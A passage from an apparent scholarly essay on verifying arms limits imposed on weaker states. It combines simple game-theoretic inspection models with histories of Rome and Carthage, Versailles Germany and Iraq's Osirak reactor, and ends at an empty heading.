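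A state that expects a more generous offer later may therefore refuse the early one and continue its program. Spaniel's rising state, by contrast, arms because it expects worse terms later. A promise about today's terms can't solve the problem in either case, because both states are acting on the terms they expect in the future.

### What inspection has to achieve

In Debs and Monteiro's game, a state that is caught loses only the cost of its investment, because the enforcing party was never going to leave it with more than it could get by fighting. An agreement can make being caught more expensive. Suppose that, compared with complying, a successful breach gains the limited party g, and a breach that inspectors detect costs it L. If they detect breaches with probability p, cheating is worth (1 − p)g − pL on average. Compliance is at least as good when

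p ≥ g/(g + L).

In the earlier example, the weapon brings 0.4 and costs 0.1, so g = 0.3 and L = 0.1, and the formula again gives a required detection rate of 75%. If the limited party would also lose trade and aid worth 0.5 when caught, L rises to 0.6 and a detection rate of one-third is enough. Benefits that the enforcing party can withdraw therefore substitute for better inspection.

Inspectors can deter a breach without visiting every site. If a breach could be at any of ten sites and they make surprise visits to two, they have a 20% chance of choosing the right one. That is enough when L is at least four times g, provided they recognise the breach when they see it and nobody learns the schedule.

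After years of clean reports, though, a government that pays for inspectors may decide that they are a waste of money. If it cancels them, cheating becomes worthwhile again. This is a reason to write the frequency of inspections into the agreement, or to give the job to a standing agency that doesn't have to justify each visit.

Inspection has to reassure the enforcing party that there is no breach, as well as deter cheating. Suppose the enforcing party thinks there is a 30% chance of a breach, and inspectors would find a breach 80% of the time. Of 100 states in this position, 30 would be cheating, and inspectors would catch 24 of them and miss 6. Those 6 and the 70 honest states would all get clean reports, so the chance of a breach after a clean report is 6 in 76, or about 8%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence.

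| Suspicion before inspection | After one clean report | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

If attacking is worthwhile once suspicion exceeds 0.5, an enforcing party whose suspicion starts at 0.6 would attack without inspections but not after one clean report. A party that starts at 0.9 would need two clean reports to refrain from attacking.

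The second report helps this much only if it could catch what the first one missed. If the prior probability of a breach is again 0.3, and half of that suspicion concerns secret sites that inspectors can't visit, no number of clean reports will bring the probability below about 18%. A sceptic can always point to a place where nobody has looked, and may be right to do so. Inspectors need access to more places, since going back to the same ones adds very little.

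False alarms are a separate problem. If inspectors wrongly report a breach in 5% of honest states, an alarm is still 87% likely to be true when the prior probability of a breach was 0.3, but only 46% likely when it was 0.05. The enforcing party should therefore want confirmation before it acts against a state it had good reason to trust, although confirmation uses up the response window.

### After detection

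In 1961, when planners were working hard on how to detect secret nuclear tests and hidden missiles, the strategist Fred Iklé published *After Detection—What?* in *Foreign Affairs*. He objected that a government thinking of breaking a treaty fears discovery only because of what the injured party might do next, which may be very little. The evidence may be open to dispute, voters may not want to pay for rearmament, and the leaders who signed the treaty may be reluctant to admit that it has failed.

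The inspection formula can include this objection. Suppose that the enforcing party punishes a breach it has detected with probability r, and otherwise the limited party keeps its gain. Compliance then requires

p × r ≥ g/(g + L).

If L is four times g, the product of p and r has to reach 20%. Inspectors who find 80% of breaches just meet that threshold if one detected breach in four is punished. If only one in ten is punished, even perfect inspection brings the product to only 10%. A government that spends heavily on raising p therefore adds little deterrence if everyone can see that r is close to zero.

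In the running example, the threat to punish a breach with war is believable only until the breach succeeds. While a breach that would take the limited party to 0.7 is under way, attacking is worth 1.3 to the enforcing party and tolerating the breach is worth 1.2. Once the breach has succeeded, fighting would bring the enforcing party only 0.2, which the limited party can match with an offer. The threat is even less believable for small breaches. If the limited party cheats its way from 0.5 to 0.55, peace is still worth 1.35 to the enforcing party, more than it would get by attacking. The enforcing party therefore needs a lesser penalty for small breaches, or the limited party can commit one after another.

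Iklé's complaint is still current. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is typically reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. But the Watson Institute's *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2021) summarises a study by the political scientist Reid Pauly, who argues that states caught pursuing nuclear weapons are more likely to return to compliance if they can deny that they ever broke the rules. The peaceful uses of nuclear technology make such denials easier. A public accusation may therefore make the case at hand harder to settle, even if it strengthens deterrence in general.

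### When inspection endangers the inspected

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, try to explain why states so often refuse inspections, even though the discussion so far suggests that more inspection helps peace or, at worst, wastes money. Fear of secret cheating can't explain the refusal by itself, because an honest state could let inspectors in. They argue that states refuse because inspectors see more than whether a state is complying. For example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles also shows how to attack the base.

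In each period of the model, the enforcing party either takes costly action (such as invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up) or offers a settlement. The limited party chooses whether to open itself to inspection, and then whether to invest secretly in arms at a cost k. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and if it does, everyone finds out. If it fails, the enforcing party detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when the limited party is open. Openness may also improve the enforcing party's prospects in a conflict and worsen the limited party's.

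An agreement has to make secret cheating unprofitable, which requires

d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + dλG.

Here d is the discount factor, S is the total value the agreement saves, and G is how much better off the limited party is with the new weapon than if the enforcing party catches and punishes it. The left side is the most the limited party could lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is detected. The right side is its expected gain from cheating.

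The agreement also has to survive open betrayal. The enforcing party could attack using what its inspectors have learned, or the limited party could expel the inspectors and start arming. If the two sides' payoffs from these options add up to more than the whole value in dispute, no settlement can satisfy both.

These requirements can conflict, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let d = 0.9, so that the dispute is worth 10 over all time. Without an agreement the parties fight a war, which is worth 6.5 to the enforcing party and 2.5 to the limited party and destroys the remaining 1. A new weapon would be worth 8 to the limited party. Each attempt to build it lowers that party's payoff by 0.1 and has a 10% chance of success. Spies alone would detect 20% of failed attempts, but the limited party gains by cheating unless at least 38% are detected, so the parties need inspectors.

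If every ten percentage points of extra detection shift 0.1 of the war payoff to the enforcing party, any detection rate between about 40% and 76% supports an agreement. If every ten points shift 0.4, detection must reach 52% to deter cheating, but above 34% the enforcing party is too tempted to betray the agreement openly. No agreement is then possible, because any inspection that is safe for the limited party is too weak to reassure the enforcing party.

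Coe and Vaynman also proved that if inspection reveals nothing of military value, an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, and detection never has to be perfect. The proof assumes that only a little arming can happen before the enforcing party can react. In the example, if each attempt had more than about a 20% chance of success, even certain detection would not deter cheating, because the weapon would too often be ready first. The result is therefore of little use when breakout time is short compared with response time.

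How many secrets an inspection exposes depends on what the treaty limits and where. Reactors and enrichment plants are few, large and slow, so inspectors can watch them without touring military bases. Turning nuclear material into a bomb is a small operation that a state can pass off as testing conventional explosives, so enforcing a ban on that step alone would require inspecting many bases. Inspections also expose fewer secrets in a country with a free press and privately owned plants than in one where the army runs the factories.

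The arms negotiations between the world wars fit this argument fairly well. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because it was hard to tell a civilian aircraft factory from a military one without going inside. Britain resisted inspections partly because its ministers worried that inspectors would find the country's stocks of war material dangerously low, and that France would then stop believing in Britain's guarantee against a German attack.

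The negotiations over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s are better evidence, because the weapons stayed the same while the inspections changed. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. Negotiators then devised narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Both sides accepted some risk of missing a violation in return for keeping their secrets, and signed the treaty in 1987. Soviet politics had also changed by then, so the new inspections can't fully explain the agreement.

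A state with forbidden weapons and an honest state with other secrets may both refuse inspection, which makes it harder for an enforcing party to decide whether to attack. Suppose the enforcing party initially sees a 30% chance that its rival is cheating and expects every cheat to refuse. If it expects only one honest state in ten to refuse, a refusal raises its suspicion to 81%, above both thresholds in the running example. If it expects six in ten to refuse, its suspicion rises only to 42%, below both. Its view of how dangerous its inspectors are to an honest state can therefore determine whether it attacks. Coe and Vaynman think that American officials misjudged how dangerous inspectors were to Iraq.

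An unarmed state may have another reason to refuse inspection. Baliga and Sjöström describe an earlier model of theirs in which the limited party doesn't know what kind of rival it faces. A rival that wants only security would attack if inspectors found weapons, while a greedy one would attack if they found none, because the victim would be easy to defeat. More information would then not always help peace, and the limited party may do best to refuse inspection whether or not it is armed. The ambiguity deters the greedy rival and reduces the limited party's need for weapons, which makes the security-seeking rival safer.

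### Whether compliance buys safety

The limited party's fear of its inspectors is part of the wider assurance problem. Thomas Schelling observed in the 1960s that a threat works only if it comes with a promise not to carry it out against someone who obeys. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argued that power makes the threat more credible but the promise less so. A much stronger state can easily attack, so little stops it from attacking or making a new demand after its rival has given in.

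Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, describes an assurance dilemma, in which measures that make a threat more believable, such as moving forces into place, can also convince the target that it will be attacked whatever it does. He thinks scholars who explain why threats fail have focused too much on whether targets believe the threats and too little on whether targets believe complying will spare them.

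Suppose that the limited party would lose 1 unit of value in a war and 0.2 units by giving up a capability. It should comply only if doing so reduces the chance of an attack by at least 20 percentage points. A threat with a 90% chance of attack therefore fails if compliance lowers that chance only to 80%, while a threat with a 40% chance succeeds if compliance lowers it to 10%. Once a threat is believable, making it more believable achieves little, but restraint towards those who comply may achieve a lot.

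Giving up a capability that was itself a deterrent can also raise the chance of war after compliance. When both sides know each other's strength, though, this happens only if something blocks further concessions, because a strong state shouldn't need to attack a weak one that will concede whatever it asks. In the running example, suppose a treaty cuts the limited party's chance of winning in the second period from 0.3 to 0.1. The limited party will then keep only 0.2 of the territory in that period instead of 0.4, but there is still no war. These worse terms alone could be enough to make a state refuse a limit. An example of a blocked concession is that the enforcing party might want the limited party's government gone, which is hard for that government to concede.

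### Third parties, stages and shared limits

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect the limited party and report only whether it has complied. In principle this removes their trade-off, because the enforcing party learns nothing else. But the enforcing party has to believe that the inspectors will report a breach, and the limited party has to believe that they don't work for its enemy. The United States reportedly used the United Nations inspectors in Iraq to gather intelligence, which probably made later offers of neutral inspection harder to believe.

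Another reply is to exchange concessions in stages. The limited party dismantles some equipment, the enforcing party lifts some sanctions, and each checks what the other has done before continuing. Under Powell's condition, neither side gains much by defecting if the steps are small enough. Each completed step is also evidence of good faith and so should reduce suspicion.

Exchanging concessions step by step works badly for capabilities that can't be given up gradually. By Krainin's reasoning about slow shifts, it also fails if the last step would leave a patient state defenceless, because that state has reason to stop at the first step. The parties can help by leaving the concessions that are hardest to reverse until late in the exchange, though the enforcing party will usually want those first.

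Limits that bind both sides leave neither helpless if the deal collapses, but they don't remove the danger that inspection creates. Coe and Vaynman report in their appendix that their main results still hold when both states can arm and inspect each other.

The level of the ceiling also affects how much a state can gain by cheating. Baliga and Sjöström cite work by Meirowitz and Sartori on why complete disarmament can be unstable. If both sides are unarmed, either may be able to arm secretly and defeat the other. Suppose forces can be high, middling or low, and only a high force facing a low one can win. Two states with low forces each have a reason to cheat. If both have middling forces, neither can win a war by building up secretly unless the other has cut its forces to save money. Coe and Vaynman reach a related conclusion that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less inspection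 than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter much less when the other side has a hundred.

Such a ceiling eases both the enforcing party's suspicion and the limited party's fear. It is of little use in a treaty meant to keep a state from getting its first bomb or a defeated enemy from ever fighting again.

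## Limits imposed after defeat: Carthage and Germany

Rome limited Carthage's forces in 201 BC, and the Allies limited Germany's in 1919. Carthage largely kept to its limits, but Rome destroyed it anyway. Germany broke its limits, first in secret and then openly, and nobody attacked it while it was still weak enough to defeat easily. If limits work as the formal models suggest, Carthage should have been more likely to be spared and Germany more likely to be attacked.

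### The treaty of 201 BC

Carthage, a trading city on the coast of what is now Tunisia, had fought two long wars with Rome. In the second, its general Hannibal invaded Italy and came close to breaking Roman power, but the Roman general Scipio later beat him in Africa, and Rome dictated terms. The Greek historian Appian gives the main ones in *The Punic Wars*, written some three centuries later. Carthage had to surrender its elephants and all but ten of its warships, stop hiring Celtic and Ligurian mercenaries, and pay 250 talents of silver a year for fifty years (a talent was about 26 kilograms). It could not make war on any friend of Rome, including Massinissa, king of neighbouring Numidia. The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen, in the text on Ellopos, puts the yearly payment at 200 talents. He adds that Carthage could not wage war outside Africa at all, and needed Rome's permission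 to wage war in Africa beyond its own territory.

The restriction on fighting did Carthage more harm than the loss of its ships. *Carthago delenda est* (Vogel-Weidemann, 1989), a review of the evidence on why the last war broke out, explains that the treaty left some borders vague. From about 200 BC, King Massinissa used this to take land. Carthage could not lawfully fight back, so it repeatedly asked Rome to arbitrate, and the Roman commissions mostly ruled in his favor. The Greek historian Polybius, who lived through the period and knew leading Romans, thought Carthage lost these cases because the arbitrators believed that ruling against it served Rome's interest.

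Carthage was worse off than the middle state in Chadefaux's three-player model because Rome, which had disarmed it, was also Numidia's ally and judged the disputes between Carthage and Numidia.

Even so, Carthage grew rich. Around 152 BC a Roman delegation that included the elder statesman Cato saw well-farmed country and a crowded city. According to Appian, the envoys came home alarmed that a hostile city so close to Rome was growing so fast. Cato reportedly showed the Senate fresh figs picked at Carthage three days before. From then on he pressed for the city's destruction, although no ancient source contains the famous Latin sentence in which he demands it. Vogel-Weidemann credits Sylvia Thürlemann with tracing the standard wording to English and French writers of around 1800.

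### The breach and the surrender

In the winter of 151–150 BC a popular faction in Carthage decided to resist Massinissa by force, without asking Rome. Carthage lost badly. Appian writes that Massinissa starved out its army of 58,000, that his son's cavalry then cut down many of the disarmed survivors, and that only a few got home. Roman envoys had arrived during the fighting, supposedly to settle it, but Rome had told them to stop the war if Massinissa was losing and to encourage him if he was winning, and they did as instructed. Rome then treated the war as a breach of the treaty.

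Carthage condemned its commanders to death and sent an embassy to apologise. When the ambassadors asked how to make amends, the Senate told them to satisfy the Roman people. A second embassy asked what this meant, and the Senate answered that the Carthaginians knew very well. Appian says the Senate had already decided on war and wanted an excuse. Polybius, in *The Third Punic War*, also says the Romans wanted a pretext that would look respectable abroad. He adds that they disagreed so much about foreign opinion that they nearly dropped the war.

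Then Utica, a large port a few miles from Carthage, went over to Rome and gave it a base. In 149 BC the Senate declared war and sent an army of 80,000 infantry and 4,000 cavalry, by Appian's count. The two consuls in command had secret orders not to stop until they had razed the city.

Carthage's envoys reached Rome to find the army already on its way, and they surrendered unconditionally. What followed, in Polybius and Appian, went in this order:

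1. The Senate granted the Carthaginians their freedom, laws, territory and property, provided they sent 300 sons of leading families as hostages and obeyed whatever the consuls ordered next. People in Carthage noticed that the answer did not mention the city itself, but they sent the hostages.
2. The consuls landed at Utica and demanded all the city's weapons. The Carthaginians handed over more than 200,000 sets of arms and 2,000 catapults.
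3. The consul Censorinus then praised their obedience and told them to leave Carthage and settle at least ten miles from the sea, because Rome intended to raze the city.

Polybius himself wrongly concluded that the war was over. One of the consuls had sent for him, but he sailed home when he heard on the way that Carthage had given up the hostages.

In Appian's account, a Carthaginian named Banno pleads that his city has kept the treaty and asks what the Romans can fear when they hold its ships, arms and elephants. Censorinus replies that the promise of freedom still stands because Carthage is its people, not its buildings, and adds that Rome is itself twelve miles from the sea. These speeches should not be read as transcripts. Polybius complained that most historians of his day made up suitable arguments for each side.

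The Carthaginians refused to leave the city. They asked for a thirty-day truce to send another embassy, but the consuls denied it. Appian describes how they then turned temples and public buildings into workshops to replace the arms they had surrendered. They held out for three years. Scipio Aemilianus took and destroyed the city in 146 BC, and Rome made its territory a province.

### What Rome was afraid of, if it was afraid

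The Greeks argued about Rome's conduct at once, and Polybius records four opinions. Some admired the Romans for removing a standing threat to their empire. Others thought Rome had acquired the same lust for domination that had ruined Athens and Sparta. A third group objected mainly to Rome's trickery, and a fourth answered that Carthage had surrendered unconditionally, so Rome could do as it liked. Modern historians still disagree about the first two opinions.

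Excavations that international teams began at Carthage in the 1970s have strengthened the case that Rome had reason to fear the city. The archaeologists found that Carthage was most prosperous in the decades after its defeat, as Appian had claimed. They also confirmed that a round basin with an island in the middle was the naval harbour, where Appian says there were sheds for 220 ships, although the treaty allowed Carthage only ten.

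Whether Carthage's circular harbour was a sign of bad faith depends on when the Carthaginians built it. Hurst and Stager (1977), in *A metropolitan landscape*, reported that pottery under the stone sheds pointed to the third century BC, before the treaty. In that case Carthage had merely failed to demolish an old dockyard. Hurst later preferred a date of about 170 to 165 BC, when berths for 220 ships would have been hard to explain innocently. The historian Hoyos dates the port to the late third or early second century BC, which could be before or after the treaty. Goiran, Gadhoum and colleagues (2025), in *Géoarchéologie du port circulaire de Carthage*, drilled into the basin to reach its first sediments, but later dredging had removed them. The oldest harbour mud they could date was from the first or early second century AD.

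Vogel-Weidemann accepted the late date. She argued that if Carthage was preparing for war, the enemy must have been Rome, since a fleet was of little use against Massinissa. Her argument is reasonable, but the known terms limited warships and did not mention docks. Appian also describes the city as having no ships at all in 149 BC. Empty sheds shorten breakout time without breaking the limit, though a suspicious Roman could still have found them alarming.

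Parts of the settlement were also expiring. Carthage's fifty years of payments ended in about 151 BC, and Rome lost the hostages that had given it some hold over Carthaginian politics, just as a faction hostile to Numidia was gaining influence there. The ban on unauthorised war remained, but Rome was losing its ordinary means of enforcing it. The timing fits the prediction that a limit is most dangerous to the state it binds as it expires. In a surviving fragment of a speech, Cato makes the full preventive argument: a man who is preparing so that he can make war whenever he chooses is already an enemy, even if he has not yet used his weapons.

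There are three main alternatives to fear of Carthage:

- *Fear of Numidia.* Ulrich Kahrstedt suggested in 1913 that Rome destroyed Carthage to keep Massinissa from absorbing it and becoming a serious rival. Ernst Badian called this absurd. Massinissa had been loyal for half a century and on his deathbed entrusted Scipio Aemilianus with dividing his kingdom, and none of the Greek critics in Polybius mentions such a motive. A milder version is easier to believe. Massinissa was nearly ninety and had several sons, so a succession war was possible, and Rome already had trouble in Spain and Macedonia. Vogel-Weidemann thought Cato may have wanted to remove one possible front in advance, though she conceded that no ancient source says so.
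- *Gain.* Mommsen believed that Rome wanted to eliminate a commercial competitor. Badian replied that the sources are silent on this and that the Romans made no attempt to use the port after the war.
- *Power.* William Harris argued that Roman leaders did not even deceive themselves that the war was defensive. They decided on it coldly and waited for a technical justification.

Vogel-Weidemann attributes Rome's destruction of Carthage to a mixture of genuine fear and a harsher foreign policy, which Rome had followed since it abolished the Macedonian monarchy in 168 BC. Rome destroyed Corinth in the same year as Carthage, though Corinth was no rival for mastery of the Mediterranean. I think the best clue to Rome's motive is its demand in 149 BC that the Carthaginians move ten miles inland. The move would have brought the Romans little money, but it would have permanently ended Carthage as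 a sea power. Rome had already beaten the city twice and limited its forces once, and Carthage had recovered each time.

### Whether disarming invited the last demand

If Appian is right about the secret orders, Rome had decided to destroy Carthage before the city gave up any weapons, so its disarmament cannot have prompted the decision. But the consuls waited until they had the weapons before revealing the final demand, presumably because they expected an armed city to refuse it. They were then slow to march on Carthage because, according to a note in the translation of Polybius, they thought unarmed people could not resist.

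Rome may also have timed its declaration of war to Carthage's weakness. The Senate had wanted war for some time but declared it only after Carthage had lost an army and Utica had offered a harbour. But Carthage lost that army in the same war with Numidia that gave Rome its pretext. Polybius's account suggests that Rome was waiting for the pretext, but nothing in the record shows whether the pretext or the weakness determined the timing.

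Carthage held out for three years with arms made in its temples, so it would at least have been harder to defeat if it had kept its weapons, including 2,000 catapults. Keeping them still might not have deterred Rome, since Carthage had just lost badly to Numidia alone.

Carthage conceded nearly everything Rome demanded, in stages, while Rome conceded nothing. War came when the Carthaginians refused to abandon their city. This was an extreme case of the assurance problem, because the Romans used each concession to make their next demand harder to refuse.

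### The Versailles limits and their inspectors

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers. Ordinary soldiers had to enlist for twelve years and officers for twenty-five. Germany could have no tanks, poison gas, submarines or military aircraft, and its largest warships were to be six old battleships. It could keep no troops or fortifications west of the Rhine or within fifty kilometres of the east bank. Allied soldiers would occupy the west bank for up to fifteen years.

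The long enlistments required of Germany were a response to how Prussia had evaded an earlier limit. In 1808, two years after crushing the Prussian army, Napoleon limited it to 42,000 men for ten years. The Prussians sent trained soldiers home early and called up recruits in their place, so the army trained more men than it had on its rolls at any one time. Later historians found that this had produced only a few tens of thousands of reservists by 1813, when Prussia turned on Napoleon, and not the hidden army of 150,000 described in patriotic accounts. Prussia escaped the limit mainly because Napoleon could no longer enforce it after his defeat in Russia, and most of the army of 1813 came from the mass conscription that followed.

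The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission began work in Germany in January 1920 under the French general Charles Nollet, and had more than a thousand officers and men at its height. It supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of artillery barrels and millions of rifles, and closed or converted much of the arms industry. For several years the inspectors did well at what the limits were meant to achieve, and by the mid-1920s Germany could not have fought France.

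The Allied inspectors did less well against concealment. German liaison officers accompanied them and often knew in advance where they were going. The general staff, which the treaty had abolished, continued under the name of the Troop Office. Much of the forbidden work took place abroad, where the commission had no right to inspect. German engineers designed submarines from an office in the Netherlands. The army trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union from the mid-1920s, and later trained tank crews near Kazan. The *Manchester Guardian* exposed some of the Soviet cooperation in December 1926, a few weeks before the commission left Germany.

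The commission failed mainly because the Allies had little will to punish German breaches, even though they had a decent chance of catching them. This was the problem Iklé described. The commission's inspectors knew about the disguised general staff and many hidden stores. After a general inspection in the winter of 1924–25 found extensive violations, the Allies delayed their withdrawal from the Cologne area by about a year, then withdrew anyway as part of a wider reconciliation with Germany. The commission's final report concluded that Germany had never intended to disarm, and the Allies shut the commission down in January 1927.

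### From the Ruhr to the Rhineland

France had tried force once. In January 1923, after Germany fell behind on reparations deliveries of coal and timber, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, its main industrial region. The German army was too weak to resist. The government in Berlin paid workers to strike and printed the money to do it, which made already bad inflation ruinous. More than a hundred Germans died in clashes with the occupiers. The strikes collapsed in September, but France gained little. Arms inspections had largely stopped for the year because the Germans would not cooperate with French and Belgian officers. Britain had disapproved throughout, and the franc fell. The settlement of 1924 lowered Germany's payments and made it much harder for France to act alone again.

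The last occupation troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years early. When Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Germany had no foreign soldiers or inspectors on its soil, but the treaty still limited its army to 100,000 men. On 3 February, according to one general's notes, Hitler told his generals that the most dangerous period would be while they were rebuilding the army. He said this would show whether France had statesmen, because if it did, France would attack before Germany was ready.

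Poland may have thought the same. According to several accounts, most of them from after the fact, the Polish leader Józef Piłsudski sounded out France in 1933 about a joint preventive war. He certainly made a show of strength that March by landing more than a hundred extra soldiers at Westerplatte, a Polish depot in Danzig harbour. Zygmunt Gąsiorowski (1955), in *Did Piłsudski Attempt to Initiate a Preventive War in 1933?*, found no good evidence of a proposal to France and treated the story largely as a legend. Wacław Jędrzejewicz (1966), in *The Polish Plan for a "Preventive War" against Germany in 1933*, defended the story using the recollections of people close to Piłsudski, who was secretive and liked to use unofficial messengers.

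The common claim that France turned down a Polish plan to stop Hitler goes well beyond the evidence. No one has produced a formal offer or a French reply. Piłsudski may have asked a serious question through a private channel, or he may have let rumours spread to push Hitler towards a deal. If he was using rumours, the tactic worked, because Germany and Poland signed a declaration of non-aggression in January 1934.

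Germany stopped hiding its rearmament in March 1935, when it announced that it had an air force and would introduce conscription for an army of 36 divisions, more than half a million men. Britain, France and Italy protested together, but in June Britain signed a separate agreement that let Germany build a navy up to 35% of the size of Britain's. Britain preferred a new limit that Germany might keep to an old one that it was already breaking. This was defensible as arms control, but it showed Germany that breaking limits could lead to better terms.

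On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent a small force of about 20,000 soldiers, plus armed police, into the demilitarised Rhineland. Only three battalions went on to the towns near the western border. France had a strong legal case, since Germany had freely reaffirmed the demilitarised zone in the Locarno treaty of 1925. But General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander, put the German force at nearly 300,000 by counting police, labour service and party formations. He had no plan for a quick limited advance and told ministers that serious action would require mobilisation. France also had a caretaker government, with an election weeks away. Britain urged restraint, and many people there saw little wrong with Germany moving troops within its own territory.

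### Why Britain and France did not fight

Under the simplest models, interwar Germany should have been a clear case for preventive war by France. Germany was weak but had enormous potential, and France could foresee the shift in power. France also expected its own strength to fall, because the low birth rate during the First World War would cut its yearly intake of conscripts by about half from 1935.

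Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy (2007), in *The Preventive War that Never Happened*, explain the outcome by distinguishing French from British motives. French leaders had a preventive motive but would not act without Britain. The British agreed that Germany was dangerous but thought their own position would improve with time. In 1934 an official committee had named Germany as the ultimate potential enemy and recommended a programme to make Britain ready in about five years. Because the government expected Britain to be stronger in 1939 than in 1936, it had reason to wait.

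Scott Silverstone (2018), in *From Hitler's Germany to Saddam's Iraq*, puts more weight on what leaders thought a war would achieve. They believed they could defeat Germany's army, but that the country would still have the same population and industry afterwards, along with a new grievance. Silverstone calls this the preventive war paradox, in which an attack meant to remove a future threat can make that threat worse. French and British leaders had recently seen this happen with the occupation of the Ruhr.

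The two accounts are compatible, but they differ on what would have changed France's decision. If Ripsman and Levy are right, a firm British promise of support might have led France to act. It might not have done so on Silverstone's account, because the allies would still have had to decide what to do after they won. The delay over mobilisation in 1936 fits Ripsman and Levy better, since French ministers spent much of the crisis asking what Britain would do. Silverstone's explanation better fits 1933 and 1934, when France needed less help and still showed little interest in war.

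His point also exposes an assumption in Chadefaux's model, that the winner of a war keeps everything until the end. In the running example, attacking is worth 1.3 to the declining state and the best peace is worth 1.2. Suppose instead that a beaten rival is certain to recover in the second period and reach the strength it would have had anyway. The declining state then has a 70% chance of a victory worth 1 now and 0.2 later, and it still loses 0.1 by fighting, so attacking is worth 0.7 × 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.74. Attacking is better than peace only if the victory has at least an 82% chance of lasting.

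Rome met this condition by leaving no Carthage to recover. No French or British government of the 1930s would have considered anything like it.

### Whether an early war would have worked

Many people have concluded that a small war over the Rhineland in 1936 would have prevented an enormous one. Hitler himself encouraged this view. His interpreter, Paul Schmidt, recalled him saying that the 48 hours after German troops marched in were the most nerve-racking of his life, and that Germany would have had to retreat in disgrace if the French had advanced.

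The military part of the claim is probably right. France would very likely have won, though it could not have counted on a bloodless success. The historian Donald Cameron Watt argued from the German orders that the troops were to fall back to a defensive line and fight there. France's best military opportunity was in 1933 or 1934, before the German army had grown much. But Germany had not yet violated the treaty publicly on the scale of 1935 or 1936, so the legal case for war was weaker and harder to present to voters who remembered the last one.

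It is harder to judge what would have followed. France could have driven the German troops out of the Rhineland and left Hitler in power, humiliated and still rearming behind the Rhine. It could have marched on Berlin, a far larger undertaking that would have required an occupation like the one that had gone so badly in the Ruhr. Or the defeat might have led the German army to overthrow Hitler. Some officers did plan a coup in September 1938, but there is no good evidence that anyone was ready to attempt one in 1936, when Hitler was popular and had not yet frightened his generals with plans for a general war.

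The case for an early war therefore depends on how much Hitler himself mattered, because almost any German government of the period would have thrown off the Versailles limits. If most of them would have stopped at rearmament and some border changes, even a modest chance of removing Hitler would have justified a war with heavy casualties, given the tens of millions who died in the one that came. But nobody in 1936 could have known that death toll. If France had attacked and succeeded, the world war would not have happened, and historians might now describe 1936 as a repeat of the Ruhr occupation, an unnecessary invasion over a few battalions in Cologne.

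### Cases that historians choose

The cases of Carthage and Germany are famous because they ended in catastrophe, so they are a poor guide to how often imposed limits fail. After the First World War, the Allies also capped the armies of Germany's partners, at 30,000 men for Austria, 35,000 for Hungary and 20,000 for Bulgaria. Hungary and Bulgaria evaded their limits, and in 1938 their neighbours agreed to let them rearm. Nobody fought a preventive war against any of the three. Finland accepted a limit of 34,400 soldiers in its 1947 peace treaty and was not attacked during the rest of the Cold War, although it bordered the Soviet Union.

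Carthage's destruction shows that handing over its weapons does not guarantee a state's safety. Germany's rearmament shows that a known treaty breach does not always lead to war, even when war would bring few losses. The difference between the two outcomes is much harder to explain, because the cases differ in almost every respect. Rome could act alone, had no war-weary voters and was willing to destroy a city, whereas France wanted an ally and had to plan for living next to Germany afterwards. Any of these differences could account for the outcomes, and two cases are too few to establish which mattered most.

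## Iraq from the Osirak raid to the invasion of 2003

Iraq was subject to two kinds of limit, and other states attacked it under both. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and in 1981 Israel bombed a reactor that the treaty's inspectors were due to monitor. After Iraq's defeat in Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to disarm. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998 for obstructing inspections, and invaded in March 2003 over weapons that Iraq had destroyed years earlier. The invaders captured the regime's records, including tapes of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers. Unlike with Carthage, historians can therefore compare what Iraq was doing with what the states enforcing the limits believed.

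### The reactor at Osirak

Iraq first asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France instead agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq a research reactor and a smaller one. Plutonium forms when uranium absorbs neutrons, and the larger reactor's design leaves few neutrons for this.

*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter 2005) collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made if nobody had interfered. The last column below assumes that a bomb needs 5 kilograms, Reiter's figure for a very advanced design that may have been beyond Iraq's ability.

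| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | about 8 months |

Making enough plutonium for one bomb would also have been hard to hide. According to Reiter, the operators would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the site continuously, IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks, and cameras would probably have monitored the pool. The work would have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could cut off. Reiter concludes that France and the IAEA would probably have noticed the work and stopped it.

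Critics pointed out that Iraq had kept IAEA inspectors away for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid, and that its agreement to admit French technicians ran only until 1989. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed during those months and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

His case is weaker for the fuel. France had already shipped about 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93%, which is suitable for a bomb without any plutonium, and this fuel survived the raid. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to build one bomb within six months from the safeguarded fuel of its French and Soviet reactors. It planned to remove the fuel between inspections, but the war began in January 1991 before it could finish. Iraq was therefore willing to exploit a gap in the safeguards, and the raid had not closed it.

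### What the raid changed

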